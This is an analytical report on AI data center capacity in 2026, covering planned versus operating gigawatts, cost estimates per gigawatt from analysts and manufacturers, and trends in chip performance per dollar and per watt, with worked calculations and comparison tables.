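Planned capacity can be much larger than operating capacity even at sites that have already opened. Anthropic and Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest operating AI data center that Epoch AI tracks, with 1,037 MW of IT capacity in November 2026. It should reach its planned 1,925 MW in 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity, at 2,263 MW, but it is not yet among the five largest operating sites. The fifth largest has 473 MW, so Fairwater must have less than that running.

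These estimates come mostly from satellite images and permits, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a single site, the error can be larger than the difference between IT and facility capacity.

Announced totals are much larger than what is under construction. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) lists Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 7 GW. Epoch AI, which counts planned capacity only if construction has started and completion is reasonably likely, projects 1.6 GW of IT capacity there in 2028. That is about 2 GW of facility capacity at Epoch's default ratio for hyperscalers. Meta may eventually build the rest, but a forecast for 2028 should not include it.

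Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and studies the industry, counted 181 GW of proposals in 2025 for data centers over 100 MW, about twice the 2024 total. Proposals since 2021 add up to 306 GW worldwide, including sites that are not for AI. The institute expects 25% of the planned power, or about 77 GW, to be in active use, assuming that half of the proposed sites go ahead and half of those reach their planned capacity. That estimate is probably too low, since it leaves out the capacity of sites that open at part of their planned size.

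Some utilities see a smaller shortfall. A survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, reported in TechInformed's *AI demand turns data center capacity into a performance problem*, found that about 19% of data centers' power requests never materialize. This figure and Uptime Institute's estimate can both be right, because a request can lead to a data center that uses much less power than its developer asked for.

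## What a gigawatt of AI capacity costs in 2026

Estimates from 2026 for the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity range from $30 billion to $57 billion. The same budget buys almost twice as much capacity at the low price as at the high one. Most of the difference comes from server costs, since estimates for the rest of the site are fairly close.

### One estimate, part by part

Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt comes from the campus with 200 MW of facility capacity. The data center itself costs about $11 million per megawatt, or $2.2 billion in total. Another $0.4 billion goes to substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection.

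Most of the $5.6 billion for computing equipment goes to the 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, a later version of Blackwell, at $4 million each:

1,170 racks × $4 million = $4.7 billion

That leaves $0.9 billion for other computing equipment.

| Part | 200 MW campus | Per GW of facility capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | $2.2 billion | $11 billion |
| Substations and grid connection | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
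| GPU racks | $4.7 billion | $23.4 billion |
| Other computing equipment | $0.9 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion |

In a March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh calculated the equipment cost differently, assigning 70% of the campus's power (140 MW) to GPU work at $40 million per megawatt. This also comes to $5.6 billion. The agreement between the two methods is mildly reassuring, but would be more so if two people had calculated the cost independently.

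The price of a rack affects the total cost more than any other input. A gigawatt of facility capacity holds about 5,850 of these racks, so each $1 million increase in the rack price adds $5.9 billion. A 10% rise in the cost of the data center itself would add only $1.1 billion.

### The site without its chips

New data centers in the United States and Canada cost an average of $17.6 million per megawatt, excluding chips, according to a guide by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield that Exame (2026) describes. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* gives the full range as $8.9 million to $23.3 million and breaks down the cost by component. Power equipment makes up 21%, or $3.7 million per megawatt at the average price. The building's shell and groundwork make up 17% ($3.0 million), a contingency reserve for overruns 16% ($2.8 million), and land 7% ($1.2 million).

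IREI's *Data center construction costs rise 21% per-MW* (2026) reports that costs have risen 21% since the guide's previous edition, in the fourth quarter of 2024, while general inflation was roughly 5%. If the $17.6 million average per megawatt rose at the same rate, it was about $14.5 million in late 2024, and the increase has added about $3 billion to the cost of a gigawatt. Some components have gone up much more over a longer period. Switchgear, the heavy switches and breakers that control power on a site, cost 60% more in early 2026 than in December 2021.

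The construction consultancy Turner & Townsend puts the US average much lower, at $12.08 million per megawatt, according to Business Standard's *What does it cost to build an AI data centre in India?*. That price covers a 60 MW air-cooled design and excludes land, utility works and computing equipment. Epoch AI adds 7–10% for liquid cooling, which would raise Turner & Townsend's figure to about $13 million. Cushman & Wakefield's average falls to $13.6 million without land and contingency. If Turner & Townsend also excludes contingency, the two firms nearly agree on construction costs, and most of the gap between their averages comes from what else they include.

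Sites for the newest AI systems cost more. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* gives $14 million to $16 million per megawatt for the most demanding builds. Goldman Sachs's *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) puts next-generation AI data centers at $15 million to $20 million per megawatt, compared with roughly $10 million for traditional cloud facilities.

Location also affects the total cost, but by a smaller percentage than it affects construction prices. Turner & Townsend's design costs $15.39 million per megawatt in Singapore and $6.83 million in Mumbai. Building in Mumbai instead of the United States would save about $5 billion per gigawatt, but the chips would cost about the same in either country.

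Van Nieuwerburgh's $11 million looks low beside these prices partly because it is per megawatt of facility capacity. At a facility-to-IT ratio of 1.2, it equals $13.2 million per megawatt of IT capacity, almost the same as Turner & Townsend's price with liquid cooling, which Epoch AI applies to IT capacity. It is unclear whether Cushman & Wakefield, CBRE and Goldman Sachs mean facility or IT megawatts.

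### Estimates for a complete gigawatt

BofA estimated in October 2026 that data centers cost $49 million per megawatt, with IT equipment making up 78%. The broadcaster CNA reports that servers cost $31.4 million and networking $4.8 million, which leaves about $2 million for other IT equipment and $10.8 million for the building, power and cooling. Infobae's *El gasto mundial en centros de datos se duplicará* (2026) describes the $49 million as an average. BofA's figure for neoclouds, which specialize in AI, is $57 million because they need more specialized electrical and computing equipment, though less space.

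Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer of AI servers, has an estimate for Vera Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips after Blackwell. In June 2026 its chairman, Young Liu, said that a gigawatt would cost about $47 billion, as Mujtaba, in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, reported. It would hold 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each:

3,557 racks × $9.1 million = $32.4 billion

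1 GW ÷ 3,557 racks = 281 kW per rack

The other $14.6 billion has to pay for everything else. Foxconn's gigawatt is probably facility capacity. Lee and Greenbaum assume 3,000 watts for each Rubin GPU, or 216 kW for a rack of 72. The 281 kW figure is 1.3 times that, which is Epoch AI's typical ratio of facility to IT capacity.

Lee and Greenbaum's own inputs give a lower total of $37 billion to $40 billion. They assume $80,500 per Rubin GPU, including its share of the server, and a PUE of 1.2. A gigawatt of facility capacity would then hold about 278,000 GPUs, costing $22.4 billion. The site would add $12.5 billion to $15 billion, depending on whether their $15 million per megawatt refers to IT or facility capacity, and new power supply would add $2.5 billion. Their GPU price, which goes with projections from early March, is probably too low. It implies only $5.8 million per rack, and Mujtaba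 cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of around $8 million for a Rubin rack's parts alone.

Bloomberg estimates that a 1 GW data center near Abilene costs about $30 billion. Exame lists $17.1 billion for chips and servers, $3 billion for electrical equipment, $1.66 billion for cooling and $2.79 billion for contingency, which leaves about $5.5 billion for other items. Exame says Bloomberg used the upper end of its estimates, so the low total is surprising. The $12.9 billion for everything except chips and servers is close to the figure for the actual campus. *La febbre per il data center più grande del mondo* (Molinari, 2026) puts the investment there at around $15 billion for the plant alone, or $12.5 billion per gigawatt over 1.2 GW.

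Epoch AI uses a general price of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility capacity. It seems to have used this price to estimate the cost of individual sites, so those estimates do little to confirm it. For example, BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* reports Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 as $12.9 billion for around 340 MW, which is also $38 billion per gigawatt.

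Epoch AI puts the cost of Microsoft's Fairwater campus at $24.1 billion, while the reported cost is about $7.3 billion. The reported figure probably excludes the chips, because it is 30% of the estimate, and items other than IT hardware make up a similar share of Epoch AI's general price ($12 billion of $38 billion).

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that installing a GB200 rack, one of the first Blackwell systems, costs $4.5 million in total: $3 million for the rack, $0.53 million for electrical systems, $0.38 million for cooling, $0.24 million for the building, $0.12 million for land and $0.24 million for other items. At 132 kW per rack, that is about $34 billion per gigawatt of rack power. The estimate excludes the cost of a power plant because it assumes that the site buys its electricity.

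The broker Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt in 2025, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Each rack cost $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. At that price, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks, or one for every 169 kW. That is 1.28 times a GB200 rack's 132 kW, so Bernstein too was probably counting facility capacity. Nvidia's figure at the time was $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein thought Nvidia was looking ahead to later, more expensive chips, and Foxconn's price for Rubin suggests that Bernstein was right.

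In the table, "unclear" means that the published accounts do not settle the point, and "probably" marks an inference from the power per rack or the number of racks.

| Estimate | Date | Chips | Cost per GW | Servers | Which gigawatt | Land, generation, contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh | September 2026 | Blackwell (GB300) | $41 billion | $23.4 billion | Facility | Grid connection included; rest unclear |
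| BofA, average | October 2026 | Unclear | $49 billion | $31.4 billion | Unclear | Backup generators included; rest unclear |
| BofA, neoclouds | October 2026 | Unclear | $57 billion | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Foxconn | June 2026 | Vera Rubin | $47 billion | $32.4 billion | Probably facility | Unclear |
| Bloomberg, Abilene | October 2026 | Probably Blackwell | $30 billion | $17.1 billion | Probably facility | $2.8 billion contingency |
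| Nvidia (Huang) | October 2026 | Unclear | $50 billion | Unclear | Unclear | Land included; rest unclear |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Unclear | $38 billion (about $30 billion per facility GW) | $26 billion, with other IT hardware | IT | Unclear |
| Lee and Greenbaum's inputs | May 2026 | Vera Rubin | $37–40 billion | $22.4 billion | Facility | $2.5 billion of new power |
| *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* | January 2026 | Blackwell (GB200) | $34 billion | $22.7 billion | Rack power | Land included, no generation |
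| Bernstein | 2025 | Blackwell (GB200) | $35 billion | $20 billion | Probably facility | Generators and turbines included |

### Why the estimates differ

Bloomberg's estimate and BofA's average differ by $19 billion, and servers account for $14.3 billion of the difference. Everything else costs $12.9 billion in Bloomberg's estimate, $14.6 billion in Foxconn's, and $17.6 billion in both Van Nieuwerburgh's and BofA's.

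Bloomberg's server cost is low mainly because a gigawatt at Abilene holds fewer racks. The campus can hold up to 400,000 GPUs in 1.2 GW, or about 4,600 racks per gigawatt, compared with 5,850 at Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. If Bloomberg's scenario matches the real site, $17.1 billion works out to $3.7 million per rack, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's $4 million. Van Nieuwerburgh allocates all IT capacity to GPU racks and assumes relatively little power goes to cooling, whereas Abilene's facility capacity is almost 1.5 times its IT capacity.

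The cost also depends on the generation of chips. If Van Nieuwerburgh's 200 MW campus used Foxconn's Rubin racks, each needing 281 kW of facility power, it would hold about 711 of them, at a cost of $6.5 billion instead of $4.7 billion. With everything else unchanged, the campus would cost $10 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The change of chips adds about $9 billion per gigawatt, enough to explain the gap between Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate and the figures from Foxconn and Nvidia.

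BofA's average could be consistent with either Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate or Foxconn's, depending on whether it is per gigawatt of IT capacity or facility capacity. BofA puts servers at $31.4 million per megawatt. Foxconn's Rubin racks cost $32.4 million per megawatt of facility capacity, and Van Nieuwerburgh's Blackwell racks cost $28 million per megawatt of IT capacity. If BofA is counting facility capacity, its total is close to Foxconn's. If it is counting IT capacity, its $49 billion is equivalent to $38 billion to $41 billion per gigawatt of facility capacity, in line with Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate.

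BofA's estimate of $57 billion per gigawatt for neoclouds is harder to explain because the bank's published breakdown covers only the average. If BofA means IT capacity, the estimate is equivalent to $44 billion to $48 billion per gigawatt of facility capacity, which is near Foxconn's estimate. If BofA means facility capacity, its estimate for neoclouds is well above every other estimate in the table.

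Differences in scope are smaller. Land costs about $1 billion per gigawatt, contingency nearly $3 billion and new power supply perhaps $2.5 billion. Including all three would raise an estimate by more than $6 billion per gigawatt.

Chips designed by the cloud companies would lower the cost. Bernstein found that racks built around custom chips reduced total capital cost by about 19%, which would have cut its $35 billion figure to about $28 billion. Amazon and Google use many such chips, so an estimate based on Nvidia racks may understate the capacity their budgets will buy.

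The evidence supports a cost of $30 billion to $41 billion per gigawatt of facility capacity for sites with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and $47 billion to $50 billion for sites with its Rubin chips. Spending in 2026 covers both generations, so a figure in the low to mid $40 billions per gigawatt is reasonable for the year as a whole.

### Capital cost and yearly cost

The annual cost of owning and running a data center is much lower than its capital cost, so using it to convert a construction budget into gigawatts greatly overstates capacity. Epoch AI's model puts the annual cost at $8.5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. Dividing a $500 billion construction budget by that figure gives 59 GW, more than four times the 13 GW that the same money buys at Epoch AI's capital cost.

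Epoch AI turns capital into a yearly cost with a capital recovery factor, the share of the purchase price that an owner must earn each year to recover the money, plus a return on it, over the asset's life. For a life of *n* years and a yearly rate of return *r*, the standard formula is:

factor = r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

At a return of 8%, for example, the factor is 0.25 for equipment that lasts five years and 0.10 for a building that lasts twenty. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility. Applied to the parts of its $38 billion price, these factors give:

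$26 billion of IT hardware × 0.24 = $6.2 billion a year

$12 billion for everything else × 0.13 = $1.6 billion a year

Adding $0.6 billion for electricity brings the total to $8.4 billion. That leaves only about $0.1 billion of the $8.5 billion for staff, repairs, taxes, water and land, so the capital cost in the model is probably a little below $38 billion. IT hardware makes up about 68% of the capital cost but 80% of the yearly capital charge, because it wears out or becomes obsolete sooner than the building.

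The yearly cost of a gigawatt depends heavily on how long the hardware lasts. In Epoch AI's model, it is about $13 billion if IT equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The capital cost is the same in both cases.

Lee and Greenbaum put the useful life of AI chips at four to six years, compared with about 20 years for buildings and often 25 or more for power infrastructure. They note that rental prices for older Nvidia GPUs, including the H100, are still high enough to suggest useful lives of at least five or six years, but warn that these prices could reflect the current shortage of computing power.

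聯合新聞網's *鴻海董座預測2030年全球AI資料中心規模衝1.6兆美元*, a Taiwanese news report on Young Liu's speech, puts hardware depreciation for a gigawatt of Rubin racks at $7.9 billion to $8 billion a year, about six times the $1.3 billion electricity bill. That matches either the $32.4 billion of racks spread over about four years or the full $47 billion spread over about six. The depreciation figure leaves out the return that Epoch AI's factors include, so it is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's yearly cost.

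Bernstein estimates the annual electricity bill for 1 GW at $1.3 billion, more than twice Epoch AI's $590 million. Bernstein assumes the site runs at full power all year and pays 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI assumes a lower price and a site that does not always run at full power.

Advertised rental prices are higher still. In October 2025, cloud companies charged $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for a GB200 rack on demand, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, which estimated that such a rack could pay for itself in about a year. A gigawatt of IT capacity holds about 7,600 of these racks, so renting them all at those prices would bring in $50 billion to $76 billion a year, roughly six to nine times Epoch AI's figure for yearly cost. Large customers on long contracts pay far less. OpenAI's agreement with Oracle works out to at least $13 billion per gigawatt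 per year.

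## How fast performance per dollar and performance per watt improve

A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips costs about $9 billion more than a gigawatt of its Blackwell chips but also does more computing. Analysts measure such gains with performance per dollar, which is a chip's peak speed divided by its price, and performance per watt, which is its peak speed divided by its rated power. Estimates of yearly improvement range from 26% to 49% for performance per dollar and from 26% to 40% for performance per watt. They differ largely because the studies cover different chips and measure speed and price differently.

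### Both measures for one chip

Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. The chip has a rated power of 700 watts and a peak speed of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1.979 × 10^15 ÷ $26,000 = 7.6 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar

1.979 × 10^15 ÷ 700 W = 2.8 × 10^12 operations per second per watt

Both results depend on the number format. A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less precise but lets the chip calculate faster. *Chip Specifications*, from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 989 trillion operations per second. That is half its 8-bit speed, so both ratios would be half as large with 16-bit numbers.

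Epoch AI compares chips that favor different number formats by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and both work out to about 1.58 × 10^16 bit-operations per second. At $26,000 per chip, that is 6.1 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar.

### Performance per dollar

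In 2022, Epoch AI studied 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year (a doubling time of T years means yearly growth of 2^(1/T) − 1). It doubled every 2.07 years (40% a year) for the 26 GPUs in the data that researchers had used in well-known AI projects, and every 2.95 years (26% a year) for the GPUs with the best performance per dollar in each month.

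Epoch AI trusted the figure for all GPUs most. The difference between AI GPUs and the rest was not statistically significant, and AI laboratories may have moved toward better GPUs as their budgets grew. If so, part of the 40% would reflect their changing purchases rather than better hardware on sale.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 AI accelerators from 2010 to 2023, of which 33 had usable prices. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, which is growth of 39% a year. Epoch used each chip's release price, adjusted for inflation, and assumed two years of use. Some chips, such as Google's TPUs, were available only for rent, so Epoch estimated their cost from Google's cloud prices, assuming 40% of the rent was profit. When Epoch later introduced its hardware database, it put the improvement for leading chips at 30% a year.

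The newest estimate, from August 2026, is 49% a year. It answers a somewhat different question: how much speed the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates:

performance per dollar = sum of (speed × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 chips and give more weight to those that sell in larger numbers. A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still gives the same growth rate.

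The 49% comes from a trend line through 12 quarters. Improvement averaged 6% a year until mid-2024, then sped up to roughly a doubling each year as buyers switched from the H100 to Blackwell. Growth from the first quarter to the last was about 40% a year. The trend line is steeper because most of the gains came late in the period.

By the fourth quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for 79% of the spending in Epoch AI's data, so the switch from the H100 could bring little more improvement. Further gains have to come from Rubin, custom chips or price cuts.

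A much longer comparison supports the 49% rate. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100, a GPU from 2016, which works out to about 49% a year over nine years. However, this comparison covers only two chips, and part of the gain came from adding circuits for AI arithmetic, which Nvidia could do only once.

### Performance per watt

The 2023 study found that performance per watt doubled every three years, or 26% a year, across the 43 accelerators with power ratings. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that it doubled every two years among the best GPUs and TPUs at each point in time. Epoch AI still uses an improvement of roughly 40% a year in *AI energy use*.

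The step from the H100 to the first Blackwell systems was slower than that. At Abilene, 1.0 million H100-equivalents spread over 400,000 GPUs is 2.5 per GPU. Each GPU has a rated power of 1,200 watts, compared with 700 watts for an H100:

2.5 × 700 ÷ 1,200 = 1.46

Performance per watt therefore rose 46% in about two years, or 21% a year. Performance per dollar rose faster. According to Epoch AI, Blackwell GPUs of this kind offer 1.76 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and more than twice that of an H100 at its inflation-adjusted 2023 price.

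Whole computing clusters have also improved more slowly than the best chips. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a 34% annual improvement in the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers, a figure taken from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI's summary of the same research reports that these systems' computing speed grew 2.5 times a year while their power and hardware cost both doubled each year. That implies performance per watt and per dollar each improved by 25% a year, though rounding could explain the difference from 34%.

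### Why the rates differ

In the table, a dash means that the source gives no interval.

| Measure and year | Hardware | Number format | Growth per year | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per dollar, 2022 | 470 GPUs | 32-bit | 33% | 29–36% (95%) |
| Per dollar, 2022 | 26 GPUs used for AI | 32-bit | 40% | 25–57% (95%) |
| Per dollar, 2023 | 33 AI accelerators | 32-bit | 39% | 27–54% (90%) |
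| Per dollar, hardware database | Leading AI chips | Unclear | 30% | – |
| Per dollar, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by sales | Bit-operations | 49% | 36–66% (90%) |
| Per watt, 2023 | 43 AI accelerators | 32-bit | 26% | 23–29% (90%) |
| Per watt, 2024 | Leading GPUs and TPUs | 16-bit | 40% | – |
| Per watt, 2025 | Leading AI supercomputers | 16-bit | 34% | – |

The intervals for performance per dollar overlap so much that the studies may not disagree about the underlying trend. The two chip-level rates for performance per watt are further apart. Rahman counted only the best chips and used 16-bit speeds, while the 2023 study included ordinary accelerators and used 32-bit speeds.

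The number format matters because chip designers have put most of their effort into low-precision arithmetic. An H100 performs about 30 times as many 8-bit operations per second as 32-bit ones, and a typical accelerator about 13 times as many. A study that uses 32-bit speeds misses those gains. Epoch AI has estimated that raw speed rose only about 20% a year and that the rest of the improvement came from new number formats and specialized circuits. Gains from lower precision will be hard to repeat, since a chip that already works with 4-bit numbers has few bits left to drop. Training also often needs higher precision than running a finished model does.

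Some of the variation comes from prices. Nvidia publishes no list price for most of its AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid from reported deals, order values and executives' statements. Its estimate for the H100 falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Using the 2023 price for 2025 would understate the chip's performance per dollar that year by 13%. Epoch AI makes this kind of error for the other chips, because it uses one price for each over the whole period.

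The 49% is also in constant 2025 dollars. Adjusting for inflation raises the prices of older chips, which increases the measured growth rate; without the adjustment, it is 45% a year. Companies state their budgets in ordinary dollars, so 45% suits a capital spending plan better.

The price of a chip is only part of what a buyer spends. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB200 GPU costs about $37,000. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* estimates that an installed rack costs $4.5 million, or $62,500 per GPU including its share of the server, building, power and cooling. If the cost of the building and its cooling doesn't fall as chips improve, performance per dollar rises more slowly for the whole site than for the chip.

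Performance per watt also depends on whether the power counted is the chips' or the whole site's. Abilene's GPUs each deliver about 4.1 × 10^12 operations per second per watt of rated power. Dividing their combined performance by the site's full 1.2 GW gives only 1.65 × 10^12 per watt, or 40% as much. More efficient cooling would raise the site's figure without any change to the chips.

### Peak speed and delivered work

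A chip reaches its peak speed only if its arithmetic units never wait for data. In AI training, chips typically reach 20% to 70% of their peak speed, according to the 2023 study. They can fall further short when a model is answering users, because they have to move so much data for each calculation.

AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters and a record of the conversation so far from memory. Between 2010 and 2023, the peak computing speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, while the amount of memory on them and the speed at which they could read it both doubled about every four years, so memory became more of a bottleneck.

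The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth did not widen with Blackwell. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200, a Blackwell GPU, with 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 2.4 times the H100's 3.35. The B200's peak speed in bit-operations is 2.3 times the H100's.

*Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay from the investment firm Wing, compiles measurements in which chips with the same peak speed had very different output. More memory bandwidth raised output by a factor of 1.9, and better software raised it by a factor of 19. Wing chose these examples, probably because they are striking, so they do not show what a typical upgrade achieves.

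Networking between chips also matters because large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so the chips that share a model have to exchange data constantly. Nvidia's Blackwell racks connect 72 GPUs over fast links, while an H100 server connects eight.

Software improvements can increase the output of installed systems. Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Nvidia raised the output of its GB300 systems on the same hardware by up to 2.7 times in six months on one inference test. Gains in training were smaller. In the latest round of MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons, Nvidia's results on unchanged hardware were 20% to 85% better and AMD's were about 20% better, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

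Lower precision improves performance because a 4-bit number takes half as long to fetch as an 8-bit one and needs less arithmetic. In tests that SemiAnalysis published in early 2026, GB300 racks achieved up to 65 times the performance of H100s when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when the GB300 switched to 4-bit numbers. The H100 has no special circuits for 4-bit numbers.

Epoch AI's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the research, each modeled request has 262,000 tokens of earlier context in memory and about 1,000 new tokens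 to process.

By this index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. The GB300's lead in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times.

The index measures potential, and real systems can fall well short of it. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a large open model, GB300 chips produced about half the output the index predicted. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because it estimates Nvidia's Rubin chip has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

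### Nvidia's claims about tokens per watt

Nvidia's own claims for Rubin are much larger. Koparkar (2026) reports in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that Rubin racks delivered up to 30 times the output per megawatt of GB300 racks in Nvidia's tests on coding tasks for AI agents. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that preliminary results on another test, using Kimi K3, showed an improvement of more than 10 times at the same response speed, but MLCommons has not yet confirmed those results.

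Power use cannot explain the difference between these claims and Epoch AI's estimate. A GB300 rack needs about 142 kW, and Lee and Greenbaum's assumption for Rubin works out to 216 kW, about 1.5 times as much. If a Rubin chip has 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, it produces about 1.45 times as much per watt.

Part of the answer probably lies in how quickly users want their replies. A system can serve many people slowly or a few people quickly. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results that MLCommons published for Rubin systems in November:

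| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user | Wait for the first token (slowest 10% of requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds or more |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds or more |

The second result has 61 times the output of the first. If a test requires fast replies, an older system may serve only a few users while drawing much of its rated power, so its output per watt falls sharply. A newer system that can still serve many users at that speed will look 10 or 30 times better. Nvidia's "up to" figures come from the conditions that most favor its new product, and a customer with slower or simpler work should expect a smaller gain.

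### Rubin, TPU and Trainium chips

Rubin's training results are closer to the long-run trend. In the latest MLPerf Training round, Rubin systems were up to twice as fast per GPU as GB300 systems. Rubin racks use 1.5 times as much power, so performance per watt improved by at most about 30%.

The improvement in performance per dollar from the GB300 to Rubin may be close to zero. Foxconn's price for a Rubin rack is $9.1 million, 2.3 times the $4 million Van Nieuwerburgh gives for a GB300 rack with the same number of GPUs. If the Rubin rack trains twice as fast, it offers 12% less performance per dollar. By Epoch AI's index, the two generations would offer almost the same performance per dollar.

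This comparison combines prices from two sources with early test results, and software for new chips usually improves quickly. At Lee and Greenbaum's lower price of $5.8 million per rack, Rubin would offer up to 38% more training speed per dollar. Even so, the figures are a reason to doubt that the 49% trend will continue through 2026 for buyers of Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, two custom chips, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, offered 5.9 and 4.4 times the performance per dollar of an Nvidia H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. For the custom chips, Epoch AI uses what Google and Amazon pay to have them made, whereas its prices for Nvidia chips include Nvidia's profit.

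Epoch AI's figures put Trainium2 about 2.5 times ahead of the GB200, but Amazon claims a smaller advantage. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, quotes the company as saying that Trainium2 has about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3, which began shipping in 2026, is 30% to 40% better than Trainium2. Amazon is presumably comparing the prices its cloud customers pay, which include its profit, and it may be counting delivered work instead of peak speed.

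Epoch AI's basis is the right one for converting capital spending, since Amazon's capex reflects what Amazon pays for its chips. An estimate of what customers get for their rent should use Amazon's claim.

Google's newest TPUs are harder to assess. Google tested a system of 8,192 of them in the latest MLPerf Training round, but there are few direct comparisons with Nvidia because the companies did not all run the same tests. The mix of chips shipped can change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined peak speed doubled. The average TPU shipped was about 21% faster than three months earlier because a larger share were of the newer type.

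### Which measure a capacity forecast needs

To estimate gigawatts from dollars, a forecaster needs to know how the price of chips per watt changes. Performance per watt divided by performance per dollar gives dollars per watt, so the two improvement rates together determine whether a gigawatt becomes more or less expensive. The rates must cover the same chips, years and number format. Epoch AI's rates, 49% for performance per dollar and 40% for performance per watt, do not, because the first describes average purchases since 2023 and the second describes the best chips over a longer period. The 2023 study's rates of 39% and 26% are safer to compare because they come from largely the same accelerators, but its data end before Blackwell.

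Software gains do not belong in that calculation. Nvidia's 2.7-fold software improvement on the GB300 changed neither the price of the racks nor their power draw, so a given budget would still have bought the same number of gigawatts.

Forecasters estimating computing power should use the performance per watt of whole systems. If that grows 40% a year, a new gigawatt built three years from now would provide 2.7 times as much computing power as one built today, compared with 2.4 times at the 34% rate for supercomputers. To estimate how many users a site could serve, forecasters need delivered output, measured on a similar model at a similar response speed.

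## Why the cost of a gigawatt changes as chips improve

A better chip gives its buyer more computing per dollar, but it can make a gigawatt either cheaper or more expensive. The cost of a gigawatt depends on the hardware's price per watt of power drawn, which can stay the same even when a chip's speed doubles. Most historical trends suggest that hardware gets slightly cheaper per watt each year, but Nvidia's recent systems have become more expensive per watt.

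### The price of a watt

Dividing performance per watt by performance per dollar gives the price of hardware per watt, because computing speed cancels out:

(operations per second per watt) ÷ (operations per second per dollar) = dollars per watt

For the H100, the two ratios give:

2.8 × 10^12 ÷ 7.6 × 10^10 ≈ $37 per watt

Dividing the chip's $26,000 price by its 700 watts gives the same answer as dividing its performance per watt by its performance per dollar. The second method is useful because researchers publish trends in those two measures but seldom in dollars per watt. The number format doesn't affect the result as long as both measures use the same one.

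The growth rates of the two measures give the cost drift of the hardware:

1 + cost drift = (1 + growth in performance per watt) ÷ (1 + growth in performance per dollar)

Hardware gets cheaper per watt when performance per dollar grows faster than performance per watt, so a given budget buys more gigawatts, and it buys fewer when performance per watt grows faster.

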